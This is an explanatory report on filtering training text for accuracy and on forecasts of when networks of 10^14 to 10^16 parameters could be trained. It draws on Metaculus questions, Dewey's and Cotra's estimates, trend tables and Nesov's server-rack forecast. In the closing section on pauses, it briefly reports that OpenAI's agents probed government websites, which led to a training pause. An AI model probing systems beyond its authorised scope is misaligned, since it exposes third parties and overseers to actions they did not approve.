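A language model could check every document. With 70 billion parameters, it would need about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to read 2,000 trillion tokens once, which is roughly 100 times Kimi K2's pretraining compute but less than 1/4,000 of what the brain-sized network itself would need. However, the checker has been trained on the same web. If it has picked up a misconception there, it will approve the 500 wrong documents and may reject the 50 correct ones, making the error even more common in the next network's training data. Penedo and colleagues treated Llama 3's ratings as the correct answers when they tested their classifier,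 which is reasonable for rating educational value but would be dangerous for judging whether documents are true.

The developer could instead trust institutions such as journals, encyclopaedias and statistical offices, and leave the checking to them. This is probably the most practical approach, because those institutions already employ people who know their subjects. But it gives a few companies a great deal of influence over which institutions are trusted, and makes those institutions more attractive targets for anyone who wants to plant a claim.

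### Disputed and minority views

Trusted sources can be wrong for a long time. A filter built on pre-2009 textbooks would have kept the old figure of 100 billion neurons for the human brain, and might have discarded a page where someone questioned it.

Classifiers also remove text for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that they may discard good text in dialects, colloquial language and the speech of particular social groups. The FineWeb-Edu classifier favoured pages about education and history over those about business, law, entertainment and travel. The network trained on the filtered text was better at predicting Wikipedia and scientific papers but worse at predicting Reddit posts and tweets in African American English.

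Losing such text narrows what a network knows as well as how it writes. For example, patients' accounts of a rare side effect may appear on forums years before a journal reports it. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites a study by Gao which found that aggressive filtering could lower performance on many tasks, because a filter's criteria for good text poorly represent the range of useful text.

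One compromise is to make low-scoring pages rarer instead of removing them all. *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023) describes developers who sampled pages at random according to their quality scores, which kept some low-scoring pages and reduced the effect of the classifier's biases. Labels are better suited to real disputes, because the network can learn who holds each view, whereas a developer who removes one side decides the dispute for every user.

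### From small experiments to 10^14 parameters

Results from small networks are a fairly good guide to somewhat larger ones. Li and colleagues trained networks of several sizes on ten selections of text and compared the smaller networks' scores with those at 6.9 billion parameters. The correlation was 0.98 for networks of 2.8 billion parameters, 0.96 for 1.4 billion and 0.84 for 400 million, so the results were less reliable across a 17-fold difference in size. A network of 10^14 parameters would be 14,000 times the size of the largest in that comparison and 200,000 times the size of Allen-Zhu and Li's largest.

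Some of these conclusions will probably change as networks grow. Strict filtering should help less, because the network would run out of filtered text. Limited room for facts should also matter less. If the 2 bits per parameter still held, a brain-sized network would have room for hundreds of times the contents of Wikipedia and the textbooks, even after a 20-fold loss of capacity. It could still miss rare facts, because they would appear no more often in the training data, although a larger network may need fewer appearances to learn them.

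Researchers have much less evidence on whether any of these methods makes answers more truthful as networks grow. They could test this at modest cost by planting the same contradictory claims in the training text of networks of several sizes, then comparing a filter, a label, extra repetition and later correction. If labels worked better in each larger network, that would be a good reason to keep doubtful text, with labels, in the training data of a brain-sized one.

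## When networks of each size could be trained

A network of 10^14 parameters, BaGuaLu, has nominally been trained, but no useful network of that size followed. Barnett (2020) asked users of Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts into one, *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026*. The 203 who took part gave it a 90% chance, and Metaculus resolved the question as yes in March 2022 because of BaGuaLu.

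### Forecasts that depended on their wording

Forecasters gave much lower odds when the question was limited to dense networks. Metaculus' *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters* (2023) has the same size and deadline but excludes mixture-of-experts networks. Its 35 forecasters put the chance at 28% in mid-2025 and 15% by about November. When the question closed on 1 January 2026, no developer had announced a dense network anywhere near that size, so on the public record the answer is no.

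Metaculus' *How many billions of parameters will the largest machine learning model trained* (2020) is a forecasting question about the largest network that anyone will train before 2030. The median answer was 1.44 quadrillion parameters in mid-2025. A few months later it was 1.01 quadrillion, about ten times the low estimate for the brain, with a range from 190 trillion to 7 quadrillion. The lower end is just above BaGuaLu's 174 trillion, and many of the 51 forecasters probably treated BaGuaLu as the record to beat. Someone who expected no useful network above 50 trillion parameters by 2030 could still have answered 200 trillion.

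Secrecy can also leave a forecasting question without an answer. In *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many parameters will it have*, Beck (2022) collected forecasts from 70 people, who settled on 1,765 billion. OpenAI never published the number, and Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would deem that a developer had used at least 10^26 FLOP to train a model. Metaculus annulled the question when forecasters put the probability at 90%. xAI's Grok 4 used about five times that threshold in 2025.

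In a play-money betting market, *An AI model with 100 trillion parameters exists by the end of 2025?*, a trader asked whether 1,400 merged copies of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, 98 trillion parameters in total, would count after a little extra training. The reply was yes, if the total reached 100 trillion. Another trader argued that a model exists as soon as its parameters have their starting values, before any training. To measure progress, the question would have to require a minimum amount of training text or a score on some test.

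### Dewey's estimate from budgets

In *Fermi estimate of future training runs*, Daniel Dewey (2021) estimated how large future networks could be from what people might pay to train them. He assumed a budget for one run of between $1 billion, comparable to large physics experiments, and $100 billion, comparable to the Manhattan and Apollo projects. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and he expected it to buy 10^19 to 10^23 within 20 to 50 years. Multiplying the two ranges gives runs of 10^28 to 10^34 FLOP.

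Dewey then estimated how large a network would need to be to match anything a brain can do in one second. Carlsmith's range for one second of brain activity is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP. Dewey allowed 10 FLOP per parameter, which gives 10^12 to 10^16 parameters. He roughly doubled this, because the way to reach a given loss with the least compute is to train a somewhat larger network and stop before it has learned all it can. The result, 2 × 10^12 to 2 × 10^16 parameters, is an upper bound because it assumes that the brain uses its whole capacity for whatever task is being compared. Dewey expected much smaller networks to be enough for many tasks.

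Dewey used the 2020 scaling laws to relate FLOP to parameters, and he later added a note that his estimate predates Chinchilla. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, his runs would train dense networks of 9 trillion to 9 quadrillion parameters, so the range still covers most of the sizes he thought might match a brain.

Computing has also become cheaper at a rate within the range he found in the historical data, which was a tenfold improvement every five to ten years. The 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar estimated earlier for late 2026 is 13 times his figure for 2020, equivalent to a tenfold improvement every five or six years. If FLOP per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, $100 billion will be enough to train the dense test networks of 10^14, 10^15 and 10^16 parameters in about 2032, 2044 and 2055.

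### Biological anchors

The best-known forecast based on the brain, Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), is about ability rather than size. It estimates when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* describes the central idea as estimating the cost of training a model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks people do, then estimating when that cost becomes affordable.

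Size here refers to computation rather than the number of synapses. Using the earlier conversion, Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation corresponds to a dense network of roughly the smallest test size.

Training compute also depends on how long a task takes to show whether it went well. A network can get feedback on a one-second task many times a day, but only once a year on a task that takes a year. Cotra therefore calculated separate totals for tasks lasting seconds, weeks and years. She added other biological comparisons, or anchors, including the computation in all the animal brains that ever evolved, and took a weighted average. Then she projected spending, chip prices and improvements in algorithms to estimate when the available compute would meet the requirement. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* summarizes the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by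 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, thought the approach was mistaken. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) opens with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used the brain's computing power to predict strong AI by about 2010. Yudkowsky did not believe that biological quantities are much help in estimating what an engineered system needs. He also expected researchers to find new methods, well before the 2050s, that would make the calculation irrelevant.

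The blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's elaborate model rested on a few weak inputs, chiefly the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper. He noted in passing that its forecast of algorithmic progress came mostly from one paper about image classifiers. Cotra had said that she had researched this part least.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 reassessment, reports John Crox's comparison of the old assumptions with Epoch AI data. Cotra had been nearly right about spending and chip prices, but her assumption about algorithms turned out to matter most. She had assumed they would improve by about 30% a year, and they became about three times as efficient each year. As a result, effective compute, which is real compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. With the new numbers, the forecast from a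 later version of the model moves from 2043 to 2030.

Astral Codex Ten concludes that no new method of the kind Yudkowsky expected has appeared so far, but that he was right to expect earlier dates.

If algorithms keep tripling in efficiency each year, a developer in 2030 could match a 2026 network with about an eightieth of its training compute. The abilities whose arrival Cotra wanted to forecast would then come sooner, but developers would have less need for a brain-sized network to achieve them. Her method could be right about when AI becomes transformative even if nobody ever trains a dense network of 10^14 parameters.

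### What Huawei expects Chinese developers to build

Builders' plans cover a shorter period and are more modest. On 17 September 2026 the Chinese company Huawei presented Peerium, a design for making up to a million AI chips work as one computer. According to Live Science's *Huawei unveils 'SuperCluster' architecture designed to make 1 million AI chips work*, Huawei says such computers could train networks of up to 40 trillion parameters. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip design arm, expects six or seven Chinese labs to aim for 10 to 40 trillion parameters over the next two years.

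Huawei sells the hardware, so it has an interest in predicting large networks. It had not yet supplied units of more than 8,000 chips, which it expected to start doing by early 2027, and it was still installing and testing a cluster of 256,000 cards.

The lower end of Liao's range, 10 trillion parameters by September 2028, requires little change. Networks would have to grow 1.8-fold a year from Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters to reach it, and 3.4-fold a year to reach the upper end of 40 trillion. Even a network with 40 trillion parameters would be less than half the size of a human brain.

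### Extending the growth in size

To extend a trend in parameter counts, one calculates

years to target = ln(target / latest size) / ln(growth per year)

The projected date for a network with 10^14 parameters depends heavily on which two networks are used to measure growth. Size grew about 1.4-fold a year from Switch, with 1.6 trillion parameters in January 2021, to ByteDance's network, with a reported 10 trillion in August 2026. At that rate, networks would reach 10^14 parameters in 2033. Size grew 2.6-fold a year from DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters in January 2025, to Kimi K3 in July 2026, which would bring the date forward to 2030. Growth from Switch to Kimi K3, both of which have published sizes, was only 1.1-fold a year, which would push the date back to about 2062.

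None of these pairs is obviously the right one. Starting with DeepSeek-R1 makes growth look faster, because larger networks already existed. The ByteDance figure is an unverified maximum for a network still in training. Starting with M6-10T gives no growth since 2021.

Earlier extrapolations of this kind were badly wrong. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues found in *Machine learning model sizes and the parameter gap* that the size of notable systems had grown ten times faster since 2018 than before. Extending the growth from the first GPT to Switch would have predicted a model with 10^14 parameters in about March 2022. By coincidence, Metaculus resolved its question as yes that month, but the language models people were using had fewer than a hundredth as many parameters. Growth stopped soon after Switch, once the Chinchilla result gave developers a better use for their compute.

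Network sizes could fall below the trend again if another scaling law favors smaller networks, or if users won't pay for larger ones. Sizes could also rise above the trend, because lookup tables like Engram could let developers add trillions of parameters with almost no extra arithmetic.

### Extending the growth in compute

Training compute has grown more steadily than network size. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025. If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year from there, it will reach the budgets for dense test networks of 10^14, 10^15 and 10^16 parameters in 2030, 2033 and 2036.

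Growth already seems to be behind that schedule. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training run would have passed 10^27 FLOP around the end of 2025 and reached 2.5 × 10^27 by July 2026, but Grok 4 was still the largest known run then. In December 2025, forecasters at the RAND Forecasting Initiative gave an American developer only an 81% chance of passing 10^27 by June 2027, and a developer elsewhere 55%. Their forecast question, *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, relies on developers' statements or Epoch AI's estimates, so a large run that nobody reports might not count.

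A slower rate of about threefold a year fits the physical limits better. At that rate, the largest training run would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of the decade, which Epoch AI considers feasible. The table compares both rates with the trends in size and with a fixed budget of $100 billion. The sparse networks activate one parameter in 32 and train on 350 tokens per active parameter.

| What is extended | 10^14 | 10^15 | 10^16 |
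|---|---|---|---|
| Size, Switch to ByteDance's network (1.4-fold a year) | 2033 | 2040 | 2047 |
| Size, DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3 (2.6-fold a year) | 2030 | 2032 | 2035 |
| Compute, fivefold a year, dense | 2030 | 2033 | 2036 |
| Compute, fivefold a year, sparse | 2027 | 2030 | 2033 |
| Compute, threefold a year, dense | 2032 | 2036 | 2041 |
| Compute, threefold a year, sparse | 2028 | 2033 | 2037 |
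| $100 billion budget, dense | 2032 | 2044 | 2055 |
| $100 billion budget, sparse | affordable now | 2033 | 2045 |

The faster trend in size comes from mixture-of-experts networks, so it should be compared with the sparse rows. Its dates almost match those of the faster compute trend for dense networks, but that agreement means little. In the sparse rows, developers will have enough compute for 10^14 parameters two to six years before the size trends reach that number, so something other than compute must be keeping networks small.

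Beyond 10^14 parameters, cost is the main reason to doubt the fivefold trend. With the same yearly improvement in chip prices, a dense network of 10^14 parameters would cost about $240 billion in 2030. One of 10^15 would cost $7.5 trillion in 2033, and one of 10^16 would cost $240 trillion in 2036, four times what all the world's workers earn in a year. Under threefold growth, the 10^15 network would still cost nearly $2 trillion. Delays between chips would also make training the dense 10^16 network take decades, whatever the budget. The 2036 date for 10^16 is not credible, and the 2033 date for 10^15 would require diverting an enormous amount of the world's income to a single training run.

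### A forecast from the memory of server racks

Networks may be staying small partly because larger ones are hard to run quickly for users. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) estimates the largest network of each year based on this limit, compute and training data.

To produce a token, chips must read the network's weights from their fast memory. Engineers can spread a large network over several racks of chips, but every token then has to pass through the racks in turn. Nesov aims for 80 tokens a second. He assumes that a technique that drafts several tokens at once lets each pass produce three, so a pass can take up to 37.5 milliseconds. Half of the memory holds the weights, at half a byte each, and the other half holds the network's working notes on users' conversations. If reading all of a rack's memory takes t milliseconds, the number of racks can be at most

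75/t − 1

For Nvidia's GB300 racks, t is 36, which allows one rack and about 20 trillion parameters. The Rubin Ultra racks expected to be widely available in 2028 have over five times the memory and can read it in only about 13 milliseconds, so four of them could serve 442 trillion parameters.

| Year | Pretraining FLOP | Active parameters | Total parameters | Most that racks could serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
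| 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 20 trillion |
| 2027 | 6 × 10^27 | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion | 83 trillion |
| 2028 | 2 × 10^28 | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 442 trillion |
| 2029 | 8 × 10^28 | 22 trillion | 650 trillion | 1,700 trillion |
| 2030 | 10^29 | 26 trillion | 790 trillion | 2,900 trillion |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion | not estimated |

On this estimate, networks pass 10^14 parameters in 2028 and 10^15 in 2031. Compute grows a little under threefold a year, in line with the slower trend above. The starting point is plausible, since the industry estimate for Mythos 5 is about 8 trillion parameters.

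The eightfold jump in 2028 is the most doubtful step. Compute only triples that year, and most of the rest comes from assuming that developers will go from using one parameter in eight to one in 30 as soon as the racks allow. If they stayed at one in eight, the same method would give about 75 trillion parameters in 2028 and pass 100 trillion (10^14) a year later. One reader of the forecast mentioned reports that Nvidia would delay the new racks, which could have the same effect.

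A shortage of training data makes the networks in this forecast larger. Nesov assumes that developers have at most 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them text. When a network needs more, he makes up half of the shortfall (on a logarithmic scale) by repeating data and half by adding parameters. By 2031 the network is four times the size it would be with unlimited data, and trains on all the available data 3.9 times. If repetition does more harm in larger mixture-of-experts networks, as Jha and colleagues found, developers would have a reason to build smaller networks than Nesov expects.

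Buyers might also decide that the gain in ability is not worth the higher price. Nesov guesses that the 2028 network would surpass Mythos 5 by about as much as Mythos 5 surpasses Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. That is a large improvement, but he estimates that reading a million tokens with it might cost $33, compared with $10 for Mythos 5. If customers preferred a smaller, cheaper network, the racks could be available for years before anyone built a network large enough to fill them.

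### Pauses and limits on compute

All of these forecasts assume that developers keep training larger networks whenever they can. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. The Associated Press reported that in September OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents had probed government websites, and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

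A pause of a few weeks hardly affects dates that are years away. Even a year's pause across the industry might not delay the largest networks by a full year, because companies could keep building data centres and then start with a larger training run. The pause would cause a longer delay if investors took it as a reason to stop paying for those data centres.

A lasting limit on training compute would have a much greater effect. If governments capped runs at 10^27 FLOP, the largest compute-optimal dense network would have about 3 trillion parameters, and the largest sparse one, by the recipe in the table, about 22 trillion. Developers could still train a dense network with 10^14 parameters under the cap if 10^12 tokens were enough training data, since one pass over them would take 6 × 10^26 FLOP.
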